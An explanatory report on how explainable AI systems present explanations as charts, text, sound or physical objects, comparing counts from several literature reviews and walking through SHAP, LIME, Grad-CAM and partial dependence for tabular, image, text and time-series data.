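# How Explainable AI Systems Deliver Explanations: Graphics, Text, Sound and Touch, by Type of Data

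## What an explanation interface is and what forms it can take

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that tries to make the outputs or workings of AI models understandable to people. Many models, especially large neural networks, perform calculations too long and complex for anyone to follow, yet banks use such models to assess borrowers and hospitals use them to read scans. People affected by the results want reasons, and the law sometimes supports their request. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation.

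An explanation interface is the part of an explainable AI system that presents explanations to people. It can use a chart, a paragraph, a voice or an object that people can hold, and people may not understand all of these forms equally well.

### From calculation to presentation

Explainable AI systems produce an explanation in two steps. An algorithm first probes the model and computes something about its behaviour, most often a list of numbers. An interface then presents the result to a person. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, built its XAI programme around this split. *Explanation User Interfaces* (Cappuccio, Esposito and colleagues, 2025), a review of 146 papers, notes that other researchers also make it. AI researchers usually propose the algorithms, while specialists in human-computer interaction work on the presentation.

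Chromik and Butz, in *Human-XAI Interaction* (2021), define an explanation user interface, or XUI, as "the sum of outputs of an XAI system" that a person can interact with directly. Under this definition, a page with a chart, a paragraph and a slider is one interface, even if it draws on several explanation algorithms. Despite the word "interact", Chromik and Butz also include static interfaces, such as a fixed picture, which present one explanation and don't respond to the user. Interactive interfaces let the user ask for more detail or a different kind of explanation.

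Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Voice and Text Explainability*, write both steps as a single formula:

U = f(E(A, M, S), C)

In this framework, A is the list of numbers from the algorithm. E turns A into a message in some medium M (text or voice) and some style S (brief, detailed or by analogy). C is the mental capacity of the person who receives the message, and U is what that person understands. The framework measures the share of the information in A that survives into U, which is 1 if nothing is lost. The test of the framework used simulated data and no participants, so its results are weak evidence about which medium works better. The notation still helps locate faults. A may misrepresent the model, E may drop or distort part of A, and a person may misread a good message. A better interface can help with the message and the reading, but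 it cannot correct A.

A project at BMW kept the choice of explanation technique separate from the design of its presentation. The carmaker has a model that recommends how much of a repair bill to cover when the warranty does not apply. Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions*, first asked 36 people who worked on these decisions which kind of explanation they would find useful. The team then chose a technique, and only afterwards designed two texts and two plots to show its numbers.

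### Technique, modality, format and data type

Four properties of an explanation are easy to confuse. The data type is the kind of input the explained model takes, such as a table of loan applications, an image, a text or a time series. The technique is the calculation that produces the explanation. The modality is the medium used to present the explanation to the user, which can be graphics, text, sound or a physical object. The format is the specific design within a modality, such as a bar chart or heatmap for graphics, or a bullet list or full sentence for text.

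The output of one explanation technique can be presented in several formats. In an experiment in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (2023), the researchers converted the driving policy of a simulated car into a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests. Some participants saw the tree itself, while others read the same logic as a template-generated description or a block of if-else program code.

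Common names for explanation techniques blur the distinction between a calculation and its display. "Saliency map" and "partial dependence plot" both appear in lists of techniques, though each name describes the picture that usually shows the result. Terminology also varies between authors. Phillips and colleagues use "format" for the medium and group it with level of detail and degree of interaction under "style". *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) separates modality from the type of interface, such as a dashboard, a chatbot or a pair of smart glasses. This separation is sensible because a chatbot can display a chart and a dashboard can contain only text.

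### The basic techniques

A local explanation gives the reasons for a single output, such as one applicant's score. A global explanation describes the model's overall behaviour, such as which inputs matter most across all applicants.

Feature importance is a set of numbers saying how much each input contributed to the model's output. It can be local or global.

SHAP values are a widely used kind of feature importance, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, derived from Shapley values, a rule in game theory for dividing a payoff among players. Their defining property is that they add up:

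prediction = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the model's average prediction, and each other φ is the positive or negative contribution of one input. SHAP values are local, but averaging their absolute values over many cases gives a global ranking of the inputs.

A saliency map is a heatmap over the input that marks the parts that most affect the model's output. It colours regions of pixels in a photograph and words in a text.

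A counterfactual explanation describes a small change in the input that would have changed the output. Phillips and colleagues give an everyday example: if you had reached the platform 15 minutes earlier, you would have caught the train. Similarly, a bank might tell an applicant that the loan would have been approved with a lower debt ratio. Such an explanation need not reveal how the model works internally, which suits companies that want to keep that secret.

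### One loan decision in four forms

Take an invented model that predicts the risk that a borrower will default. Its average prediction over all applicants is 0.30, and for one particular applicant it predicts 0.59. SHAP divides the difference among three inputs. The applicant's debt ratio adds 0.22, missed payments add 0.12, and income subtracts 0.05:

0.30 + 0.22 + 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.59

SHAP calculates a figure like 0.22 by starting with none of the applicant's details filled in, when the expected prediction is the average, 0.30. It then fills in the details one at a time and records how much each changes the expected prediction. The size of the change can depend on the order. For example, the debt ratio might add 0.20 if it goes in before the missed payments but 0.24 if it goes in after them, because the two together raise the prediction by more than the sum of their separate effects. Three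 inputs have six possible orders. The debt ratio comes before the missed payments in half of them and after in the other half, so its SHAP value is the average, 0.22.

A bar chart of the explanation has one bar per input, pointing right if the input adds risk and left if it reduces risk. Readers can see without doing arithmetic that the debt bar is almost twice as long as the bar for missed payments. The sum is harder to see because every bar starts from zero. A waterfall chart fixes this by starting each bar where the last one stopped, which shows that format matters even within one modality. Neither chart explains what a debt ratio is, and neither will help much if the reader doesn't understand why the explanation starts at 0.30.

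The written version might read: "Your estimated risk of default is 0.59, against an average of 0.30, mainly because of your debt ratio (+0.22) and missed payments (+0.12); your income lowered it slightly (−0.05)." Readers get the exact figures and don't need to know how to read a chart. Haas and colleagues add that an employee who has to pass a decision on to a customer can reuse the wording. However, readers have to work out the relative size of each factor's effect themselves, and if a model had thirty inputs, the writer would have to write a very long sentence or leave most of them out.

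The word "because" in the sentence can also mislead readers. SHAP values do not in general show what would happen if the applicant paid off some debt. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, stress that most methods of this kind compute associations relative to a chosen starting point, and that these become causal effects only under assumptions that researchers rarely state. Readers can misinterpret a bar of length 0.22 in the same way, but ordinary prose makes this mistake more likely.

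If spoken aloud, the explanation would probably shrink to something like "Your risk came out at about 59 percent, roughly twice the average. Your debts counted most, then your missed payments, and your income helped a little." Speech works for people who cannot see a screen or whose eyes are busy, and it is hard to miss. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), people played a fast-paced game with an AI agent that explained itself in text or audio. Several players who got text did not notice the explanations until later sessions, while everyone who got the same content as audio noticed it, but the two groups performed about equally well. Listeners have to remember the figures because they cannot glance back at them, and they cannot skip ahead. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compared ratings of AI answers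 in general, suggests that readers pass over stray formatting that disrupts listeners when a voice reads it out.

Physical blocks could show the same numbers. At one centimetre for every 0.02 of risk, the average is a block 15 centimetres tall, the debt ratio adds 11 centimetres and the missed payments add 6. People can add the contributions by stacking the blocks, and can compare them by touch or pass them around a table. Income is harder to show because it lowers the risk, and a block can't have a height of minus 2.5 centimetres. The designer has to cut a piece off the tower or use another convention. Each applicant also needs a new set of blocks. People are more likely to make the causal misreading with blocks than with prose, because removing the debt block lowers the tower by exactly 11 centimetres.

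None of the four forms shows that debt and missed payments together add 0.04 beyond their separate effects. SHAP included that amount in the two averages, and an interface that receives only those averages cannot recover it. A different algorithm might have ranked the inputs differently. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 (1 would mean identical rankings).

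### The trouble with "visual"

Reviews of explanation interfaces usually call charts, heatmaps and diagrams "visual" to distinguish them from text, but "graphical" is a safer word because people also read text with their eyes. Written explanations belong with charts if explanations are classified by the sense that takes them in, but with speech if they are classified by whether they use language. Phillips and colleagues classify by language, grouping written reports and speech as "verbal", apart from "visual and graphical". Cappuccio and colleagues list "visual", "text", "natural language" and "video" as separate modalities, although natural language normally reaches a user as text or speech, and video is visual.

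Some cases remain hard to classify. If the loan model also reads a letter from the applicant, and the interface shades the words that raised the predicted risk, the result is both text and graphic. One way to sort such cases is to consider whether the explanation would remain without its styling. Removing the shading from the letter would remove the explanation, because the words were only the model's input. Zhang and colleagues observe that textual explanations often use bold, italics or underlining for key points, and removing that formatting would only slightly reduce the emphasis. A reviewer could still reasonably classify the shaded letter as graphics, text or both, and the choice would slightly change a count of modalities.

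### Most used and most useful

Such counts record what researchers build. Finding out whether a form serves its users takes a study in which people use the explanation. Charts, for example, may be common partly because many software libraries, as Haas and colleagues point out, support them ready-made.

The popularity of a design among researchers is weak evidence that it explains well. Cappuccio and colleagues observe that the literature seems to prefer combinations of text and graphics, and take this as a sign that combinations "may provide the most effective explanations". They may well be right, but direct comparisons would be better evidence. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of user studies, found only limited research on modality.

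People may prefer one form of explanation but perform better with another. When Haas and colleagues asked 23 people at BMW to choose among the two texts and two plots, they most often chose a text that contrasted the factors supporting a customer's request with those supporting a lower payment. The survey collected preferences and opinions but did not test whether the text improved anyone's decisions. *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) cites an experiment by Szymanski and colleagues in which participants disliked textual information but performed better with it, though participants in the paper's own study showed no such advantage.

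## How often each form appears in published interfaces

Several research teams have counted the forms of explanation in published interfaces. Most found more graphics than text, very little sound and almost no use of touch, but one survey found more text than graphics. The counts come from systematic reviews, in which a team searches databases with a fixed query, discards papers according to written rules and labels the rest. The query, rules and labels affect the totals and differ a good deal between teams.

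### From 7,084 records to 140 labels

Cappuccio and colleagues searched the ACM Digital Library, IEEE Xplore and Scopus between June and December 2024 with this query:

("xai" OR "expla*") AND ("user" OR "human") AND ("interface" OR "interact*")

The asterisk matches any ending, so "expla*" covers "explainable" and "explanation", but also "explain", which appears in papers on any subject. The search returned 7,084 records, or 6,095 after duplicates were removed. The team excluded another 1,023 because it accepted only full or short papers, not posters or demos, published in English since 2013 in reasonably well-ranked conferences or journals. Three researchers independently screened the titles and abstracts of the remaining 5,072 and kept 414, then read those in full and kept 142. The team followed the references and citations of these papers, found 148 more candidates and kept four, for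 a total of 146.

The three researchers agreed well about which papers to include, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This does not measure how consistently people would label an interface as "visual" or "text".

A paper also had to include a user study, use an explanation algorithm and involve an AI model. The reviewers relaxed the AI model requirement for Wizard of Oz studies, in which researchers fake the AI system's output. The totals therefore cover only interfaces that were tested with users.

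These are the counts, with each one's share of all the labels:

| Label | Count | Share of 140 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 76 | 54.3% |
| Text | 50 | 35.7% |
| Natural language | 6 | 4.3% |
| Audio | 3 | 2.1% |
| Tangible | 2 | 1.4% |
| Video | 1 | 0.7% |
| Other | 2 | 1.4% |

Heatmaps were the most common graphic, followed by bar charts and trend lines. The six interfaces labelled "natural language" arguably belong with the 50 labelled "text", since natural language mostly reaches users as writing. Combining the two groups brings text to 56, or 40 percent, and reduces the lead of graphics over text from 26 labels to 20.

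The table has no row for hybrids, which combine text and graphics and which, according to the reviewers, the literature seems to prefer. The reviewers also counted 95 interactive and 47 non-interactive interfaces, 142 in all, but the table has 140 modality labels. If every hybrid had received two labels, the total should be well above 142, unless many other interfaces had received none. With 40 hybrids, for example, 42 other interfaces would need to have no label, which is hard to believe.

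More likely, the reviewers recorded one main modality for nearly every interface, although their description of the category mentions combinations as a possible value. But they must have given some papers more than one label for explanation technique, because those labels add up to 160, more than the number of papers. The preference for hybrids may well be real, since the reviewers read the papers, but their table can't confirm it. The 76 "visual" interfaces are best understood as mainly visual, and an unknown number of them also contained written explanations.

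### Reviews that treat hybrids differently

An older review shows how much a separate label for hybrids can matter. In December 2020, Chromik and Butz searched the ACM Digital Library for papers from human-computer interaction conferences and journals, without requiring a user study. They began with 146 results and ended with 91 publications. Of these, 57 presented an explanation interface, and the other 34 were conceptual papers about interaction.

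Their diagrams sort the interfaces by form, and the references in them add up to 61, slightly more than the stated 57. Graphics alone appeared in 27, text alone in 19 and both in nine. Of the other six, three were chat interfaces, one was "verbal" and two explained by showing examples, one of them with text. A typical entry under graphics is a set of saliency maps for an image classifier. One of the nine interfaces with both graphics and text, from a study of classification in criminal justice, combined written explanations with an interactive table of the model's correct and incorrect predictions. Its users could switch from a chart to full sentences.

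Hybrids made up only about 15 percent of this sample, so they were not the most common form in 2020, at least in this part of the literature. Counting only the pure cases, graphics lead text by 27 to 19. If each hybrid counts as both graphics and text, and the chats and the written example count as text, graphics lead by only 36 to 32.

The diagrams also separate static interfaces from interactive ones. Text alone was more common than graphics alone among the static interfaces (14 against 11), but less common among the interactive ones (five against 16). All nine hybrids were interactive. These numbers are small and come from one review, but they suggest that a search limited to interactive systems will find a higher proportion of graphics than a search that also includes static ones.

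Zhang and colleagues also report that the form of an explanation varies with the kind of interface. They searched eight databases in September 2023, ran a further search in January 2024, and kept 100 articles with user studies. Their review covered interactive information systems, which include search engines, recommender systems and phishing warnings as well as newer AI tools. Of the 100 articles, 85 described the design of their explanations. Three of these used video, and one used voice through smart glasses.

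The survey gives no totals for text and graphics, so it's unclear which was more common. It reports that "a considerable number" of studies combined modalities, most often graphics with text. Dashboards, desktop programs, mobile apps and the one virtual-reality system relied mainly on graphics, while the chatbots and pop-up messages used only text. Text makes sense for a pop-up, which has little room for a chart and only a few seconds of the user's attention. But the sample had only four chatbots and two pop-ups, too few to show that such interfaces have to be textual.

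### Graphics in medicine, and two meanings of "graphical"

The most lopsided count comes from medicine, where graphics of some kind were the main output of 41 of 42 interfaces. *Intelligent systems in healthcare* (Cálem, Moreira and Jorge, 2024) reviewed interfaces that could be used in medical diagnosis, starting with 1,539 papers from a search of four databases in March 2024. Its table sorts the interfaces by output, with 31 under charts, six under images, four under networks (diagrams of nodes and links) and one under natural language.

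The reviewers' selection of papers favoured this result. Their search query included "visual analytics", the field that builds interactive charts for exploring data, although it also included words beginning with "dialo", such as "dialogue". They excluded papers that focused on patients or the general public, who might find plain sentences more useful than specialists do. Despite the review's title, 17 of the 42 interfaces were general-purpose tools that the reviewers judged relevant to medicine. The only interface classified under natural language was one of these, so none of the 25 interfaces built for healthcare had text as its main output.

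The labels understate how many interfaces used text. Cálem and colleagues recorded only the main kind of output for each interface, to keep their groups distinct, but they acknowledge that many interfaces had several. Elsewhere in the review they describe written output in at least nine of the 42 interfaces. They classed as charts an interface that showed clinicians a scatter plot with a written summary, as well as the experiment by Szymanski and colleagues, which compared graphics, text and a hybrid of the two. The only interface they classed as natural language is a chatbot that also displays plots. Counting every form present would raise the share of interfaces with text from 2 percent to at least 21 percent.

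Cálem and colleagues add that charts dominate even though medical professionals usually work with images and written language. Many of the charts came from tools for exploring models and data in depth, and only two of the interfaces built explanations into software that clinicians would use in their normal work.

"Graphical" can also describe the whole screen rather than the explanation. *How Human-Centered Explainable AI Interface Are Designed and Evaluated* (Nguyen, Canossa and Zhu, 2024) surveyed 53 publications from the ACM Digital Library, dated between January 2000 and May 2022, that included at least one user study. It states that all the explanation interfaces in the sample were graphical. This seems to mean that the interfaces had a screen with things to look at and click, because two of them were chatbots and others gave explanations in sentences, so fewer than 100 percent used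 charts or heatmaps.

Nguyen and colleagues recorded what designers said their interfaces had to have, but did not give a table of modalities. "Human language" was one of the three most common requirements, along with interactivity and a display that adapts. Some designers wanted the system to explain its predictions in words people could understand, and others wanted users to be able to converse with it. Audio feedback was among the rarest requirements.

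One interface in this survey is hard to classify as text or graphics, like the earlier example of a loan applicant's letter with shaded words. It showed the data of 16 loan applicants in a spreadsheet-like layout, with the model's decision on each. Users could sort the columns or change a value to see whether the decision changed. People read a spreadsheet's words and numbers, but they also scan it by position, as they would a chart.

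### A survey in which text leads

Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) found the contrary result in *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, a survey of studies on how AI systems and their explanations affect users' trust. Textual interfaces appeared in 45 papers and visual or graphical ones in 28. Text makes up 62 percent of the combined total, compared with 40 percent for text and natural language in the table by Cappuccio and colleagues.

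Visser and colleagues defined both text and graphics broadly. Their example of text is a worded explanation of the model's output, but they treat any descriptive information about a model as possible explanation content, including its accuracy, training data and limitations. A line telling participants how often the model is right would therefore count as part of the explanation. Their graphical group includes saliency maps and graphs, but also video and interfaces that simply display the input image. Because both definitions are broad, the breadth of the text definition alone can't account for the result.

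The four reviews that give figures for both forms look like this side by side:

| Review | What the figures count | Graphics | Text | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chromik and Butz | 61 references to interfaces | 27 | 19 | 9 |
| Visser and colleagues | Papers on user trust | 28 | 45 | No separate figure |
| Cálem and colleagues | Main output of 42 interfaces | 41 | 1 | No separate figure |
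| Cappuccio and colleagues | 140 modality labels | 76 | 50, or 56 with natural language | No separate figure |

### Why the counts disagree

Differences in search date do not explain the disagreement. Graphics outnumbered text by about 1.4 to 1 in Chromik and Butz's 2020 search and about 1.5 to 1 in Cappuccio and colleagues' 2024 search. The trust survey appeared between those dates, so a change in researchers' preferences could explain the disagreement only if they had turned to text and then back to graphics within four years.

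Labelling explains part of the gap, but graphics still lead by 76 to 56 after "natural language" is merged with "text". The missing hybrids of graphics and text matter more. In Chromik and Butz's sample, nine of the 36 interfaces with graphics, or one in four, also had text. If the same share of the 76 "visual" interfaces contained a written explanation, the text count would rise by 19 to 75, almost level with graphics. To reach the ratio in the trust survey, however, about 66 of the 76 would need written explanations, which seems too many unless chart labels count as text.

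The field of application could also matter. Health was the largest field in the review by Cappuccio and colleagues, with 38 papers, and the medical review suggests that health interfaces are overwhelmingly graphical. Among the trust studies that named a field, eight covered entertainment, the most common field, and four covered medicine. Graphics led in most fields in the Cappuccio review, so it is too strong to assume that all 38 health papers used graphics. Under that extreme assumption, excluding them would reduce the graphics count to 38, behind text at 56. The type of data probably contributes too, since tables and images made up most of that review's sample.

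This leaves the rules for including papers. Both teams collected studies with participants, so requiring a user study can't explain the difference, but the kinds of study differ. Visser and colleagues report that most of their papers do not clearly specify the underlying model, often because the researchers simulated one. Simulation gives researchers full control over what participants see and how often the system errs. It also makes text convenient, because a researcher can write "The system recommends this film because you liked two others by the same director" without a model or an explanation algorithm, whereas a believable heatmap takes more work to fake. Cappuccio and colleagues also included simulated studies, but they required an explanation algorithm, and most algorithms output a set of numbers that is easy to plot.

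The participants may also have made a difference. Most of the trust papers did not target a particular type of user, and researchers often recruited people through online platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the review by Cappuccio and colleagues, experts in the field of application were the largest group, with 48 papers, compared with 38 for non-experts. Researchers have a reason to use text when they can't assume that participants can read a specialised chart.

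Two thirds of the interfaces in the sample of Cappuccio and colleagues were interactive, compared with about half in that of Zhang and colleagues and less than half in that of Nguyen and colleagues. The query of Cappuccio and colleagues required "interface" or a word beginning with "interact". The differences probably reflect different samples more than different labelling, because it is easier to tell whether an interface responds to its user than whether it is mainly visual. Trust experiments often compare a condition with an explanation to one without it, and a fixed sentence is enough for that. If text is most common among static interfaces and graphics among interactive ones, as in the 2020 sample, the findings of both reviews could be correct for the papers they covered.

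The choice of papers and the missing hybrids probably explain more of the gap than differences in field or date. To be sure, someone would have to relabel both sets of papers with the same scheme, allowing several labels for each interface.

### Where the counts agree

All the reviews found that sound and touch are rare. Audio and tangible explanations together received five of the 140 labels in the largest table above. Zhang and colleagues found one voice interface among 85 papers, and Cálem and colleagues did not list sound or touch as the main output of any interface. The reviews agree on this even though they searched different fields, databases and years, so the finding is much more reliable than the ranking of graphics and text.

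The exact figures for the rare forms are less reliable. Cappuccio and colleagues put the number of papers that measured trust at 33 in one table and 28 in another, and Chromik and Butz's diagrams contain four more references than the stated number of interfaces. Errors of this size hardly affect a total of 76, but they could double a count of two or three or reduce it to zero. The table has three audio explanations and two tangible ones, which is too small a difference to show that audio is more common.

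### What a count of papers leaves out

These reviews mostly leave out commercial products, so they may miss a bank's explanation of refused loans even if it reaches a million customers. Cappuccio and colleagues excluded grey literature, which they define as preprints and tools not published in an academic venue, however popular the tools are. They also excluded demos, posters and workshop papers, where designers often first show unusual interfaces.

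The reviews also omit much of the technical literature. Visser and colleagues cite a survey by Adadi and Berrada in which only 5 percent of works on interpretable machine learning considered how to evaluate the methods. Reviews that require a user study therefore exclude most papers that propose explanation algorithms. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed relevant work at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, because they searched only the ACM's library. If technical papers mostly illustrate their methods with heatmaps and plots, the reviews understate how far graphics outnumber other forms.

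Each paper also counts equally toward the totals, however many people took part in its study. The studies in the survey by Zhang and colleagues had between 3 and 680 participants.

A paper counts the same even if its participants found the explanation useless. In Cálem and colleagues' sample, feature importance was the most common type of explanation, but it had mixed results with medical experts. Users unfamiliar with machine learning often misunderstood it, and in one study experts found heatmaps uninformative.

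Many of the underlying studies were not designed to test which form works best. Of the papers that Cappuccio and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured trust and 30 measured understandability, but only 14 measured how well people performed a task. Zhang and colleagues found 126 quantitative measurements of explainability, of which only four concerned modality, for instance by asking users which presentation they preferred.

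The counts are also becoming outdated. The most recent search ended in December 2024, and papers published that year describe systems that researchers had built and tested earlier. Cappuccio and colleagues argue that delay is not much of a problem for their review, because they finished it five months before submitting it. Five months is short for most subjects, but language models have since made written explanations and conversations much easier to produce. The counts for "natural language" labels (six) and chatbots (a handful) have probably changed most.

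## How the form varies with the type of data

The totals for graphics and text combine systems that read loan applications with systems that read X-rays or heart-rate signals. The type of input limits what an explanation can refer to. An explanation can refer to a column in a table by its name, such as "debt ratio", but to a pixel only by its position and colour.

Cappuccio and colleagues labeled the interfaces in their review by the type of data behind them. Tables account for 61 of the 138 labels (44 percent), followed by images (26), text (19), time series (13), video (6), mixtures of data types (4) and audio (2). Four labels are "unknown" and three are "generic".

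The reviewers also drew a chart that crosses the form of explanation with data type, field of application and type of user. They discuss the pattern without giving counts for individual combinations. Graphics lead most clearly for tables and images, but they also appear with text and time series. Written explanations remain common for tables. Audio explanations appear in mobility, which is a field of application rather than a data type.

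*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) gives figures for one field. The reviewers searched five databases in May 2024 and kept 82 user studies. Unlike Cappuccio and colleagues, they accepted only studies with a real model, and the explanations had to come from an algorithm. The two samples contain these types of data:

| Data type | Cappuccio and colleagues | Healthcare studies |
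|---|---|---|
| Tables | 61 | 35 |
| Images | 26 | 27 |
| Text | 19 | 4 |
| Time series | 13 | 12 |
| Video | 6 | 8 |
| Networks of nodes and links | No separate figure | 7 |
| Audio | 2 | 1 |
| Mixed, unknown or generic | 11 | No separate figure |

Of the 82 healthcare studies, 58 explained with graphics alone, ten with text alone and 14 with both. At most ten studies of any one data type therefore lacked graphics, so at least 25 of the 35 table studies and 17 of the 27 image studies included them. For time series, the minimum is only two of 12, which is too low to be informative.

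### Tables: bars, curves and rules

Most explanations for tabular data begin as a list with one score per column. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) sorts 312 papers that introduced explanation methods. It defines feature importance as a set of one-dimensional scores, and a heatmap as a map of scores with at least two dimensions.

The form of an explanation depends largely on the layout of the input. The columns of a table have no natural order, since a bank could store income before or after debt, so a designer can sort their scores by size and draw a bar for each. The pixels of a photograph have fixed positions, so their scores have to be shown in those same positions.

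Cálem and colleagues found the same division in medical interfaces. Designers mostly showed feature contributions in charts, primarily bar plots. For networks they tended to thicken the lines that contributed most, and for images they coloured the pixels. A few interfaces put the contributions into sentences.

LIME is another common source of bar charts. To explain one applicant's score, it makes many altered copies of the applicant's row and records the model's prediction for each. It then fits a simple linear formula to these predictions, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Each bar shows one of the formula's weights.

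A LIME chart can look just like a SHAP chart, but its bars describe a simple formula that only approximates the model and may fit it badly. Readers can't tell from the bars how good the fit is.

A beeswarm plot shows the SHAP values of many cases at once, with one row per input and one dot per case. The horizontal position of a dot is the SHAP value, and its colour usually shows whether the input was high or low. Dots that would overlap pile up into a swarm. In the loan example from the start of this report, the applicant would have a dot at +0.22 in the row for debt ratio, probably in the colour for high values. The plot can show that an input matters a lot for a few people and hardly at all for everyone else, which a bar of average importance would hide. It is also harder to read than such a bar, because readers have to keep track of rows, positions and colours together.

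Partial dependence plots are curves that show how the average prediction changes with one input. To draw one for the debt ratio, the computer sets every applicant's debt ratio to, say, 40 percent, leaves their other details alone and averages the model's predictions. This gives one point on the curve:

PD(x) = (1/N) × Σ f(x, other details of applicant i)

Here f is the model, x is the chosen debt ratio and the sum runs over all N applicants. Repeating the calculation for other values of x completes the curve.

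The average can hide opposite effects. If a higher debt ratio raised the predicted risk for half the applicants and lowered it by the same amount for the other half, the curve would be flat. Individual conditional expectation plots, which Cappuccio and colleagues describe as an extension, avoid this by drawing a separate line for each case. But with thousands of applicants, the lines overlap and become hard to tell apart. Another variation changes two inputs together and often shows the result as a heatmap, so heatmaps are not used only for images.

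Other techniques produce output that is already close to a sentence. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a systematic review, gives an example of a rule from a model that predicts income: if the country is the USA and the age is over 28 and at most 37, then the salary is above $50,000. A short template can put such a rule into words, using the column names as nouns. Counterfactuals are just as easy to put into words.

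These techniques help account for the amount of text in explanations of tables. The review by Cappuccio and colleagues assigned 160 technique labels, of which 28 were for counterfactuals, 14 for decision rules, and 59 for feature importance or Shapley values. The same technique can be presented in different forms, though. One of the medical interfaces that Cálem and colleagues reviewed showed a counterfactual as a bar plot.

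The counts also depend on how rules are classified. The 2020 review treats rules as a separate format, more structured than text, and bare numbers as another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Interpretation of Food Models* (2025) uses the same categories and found no work with textual explanations. It might have found some if it had counted written rules as text.

### Images: from activations to a heatmap

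Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2017, is a standard way to make a heatmap for an image classifier. It works with convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, while filters in the last layers respond to larger shapes such as an ear or a wheel.

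Grad-CAM usually takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer and combines them in four steps:

1. It takes the network's score for one class, such as "cat".
2. For each feature map, it calculates how much the score would change if the numbers in the map rose slightly. The average over the whole map becomes the map's weight.
3. It multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero.
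4. It stretches the resulting grid to the size of the image and lays it over the image in colour.

In symbols, if y is the score and A_k(i, j) is the number in row i and column j of map k, then:

weight_k = average over all i and j of ∂y/∂A_k(i, j)

heatmap(i, j) = max(0, Σ_k weight_k × A_k(i, j))

For example, a network might have only two feature maps, each with four cells. The map for pointed ears has a weight of 0.5 because it raises the score for "cat". The map for wheels has a weight of −0.25.

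| Cell | Ears | Wheels | Weighted sum | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

The user sees a bright patch at the top left and a faint one below it. The right half stays dark even though it counted against "cat", so it looks the same as a region that had no effect. The labels "ears" and "wheels" don't appear. A real network has hundreds of unnamed maps, so the heatmap shows where the evidence is but not what it is. A written explanation would need an extra step to name the contents of the bright patch.

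The heatmap is also less precise than it looks. ResNet-50, a widely used network, reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a final grid of seven by seven, so each cell covers about 32 by 32 pixels. Stretching this grid to the size of the image gives the coloured patches their smooth edges.

LIME produces a similar picture without using the network's internal workings. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes how LIME groups neighbouring pixels into patches called superpixels, hides a random selection of them under a neutral colour such as black, and records the network's prediction. After many repetitions, LIME fits a linear formula that gives each patch a weight, then highlights the patches with high weights.

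A plausible heatmap can still misrepresent the model. Nauta and colleagues describe a test in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned parameters with random ones and generated the heatmap again. If the heatmap hardly changes, it cannot depend on what the network learned. A correct heatmap must pass this test, but passing does not prove that a heatmap is correct.

Besides heatmaps, explanations for images can use a box or an outline around the decisive region, or similar images from the training data. The healthcare review includes a system by Röhrl and colleagues for classifying cells under a microscope. It shows users which parts of a cell influenced the classification and lets them compare the cell with examples from similar classes.

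### Text: highlighted words and written reasons

The same version of LIME works on text if it removes words instead of blacking out patches. Suppose a model rates the sentence "The plot drags, but the acting is superb" as positive. If the rating falls sharply whenever "superb" is missing, LIME gives the word a high weight and the interface shades it. Some of the graphics that Cappuccio and colleagues found with text data could be shaded text like this, as in the loan applicant's letter.

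A written reason for the same rating might be: "The reviewer's praise for the acting outweighs the complaint about the plot." The word "outweighs" relates the praise to the complaint, which shading cannot do. Researchers can train a model on human-written explanations to produce such reasons, a method Nauta and colleagues call supervised explanation training. The training rewards sentences that resemble human explanations, but these may not describe the model's own calculation.

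Highlights are easier to check against the model than written explanations are. If the highlighted words are enough to explain the output, the model should give the same output when it receives only those words, a test Nauta and colleagues call the preservation check. If the words are necessary, removing them should change the output, which they call the deletion check. Researchers have also applied the preservation check to written explanations, but it suits highlights best because they are already part of the input.

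Cappuccio and colleagues use "rationale" for a short, coherent passage of the input that is enough on its own to reproduce the prediction. Other researchers also use the term for newly written reasons. A passage copied from the input is text, but it serves the same function as a highlight.

People use highlights partly to check the model against their own expectations. In a study quoted in the healthcare review, of a system that classifies medical articles, participants checked whether the most and least influential sentences were the ones they expected. A match may reassure users, but the model could have relied on those sentences for a bad reason.

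### Time series: marked lines and summaries

Researchers applied explainable AI to time series, such as heart-rate recordings, later than to images and text. *Explainable AI for clinical and remote health applications* (2022), a survey of work on tables and time series, notes that researchers devised most existing techniques for images or text. These techniques may not suit other data without changes.

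A heatmap of a time series colours a strip of time according to its importance. Schlegel (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, warns that even experts find such heatmaps rather hard to interpret, and presents line plots as an alternative. These can keep the signal's usual shape and use colour to mark the stretches that affected the output. Even then, a marked stretch of a heartbeat shows only when something mattered, not whether it was the height of a peak, its width or the time since the last one.

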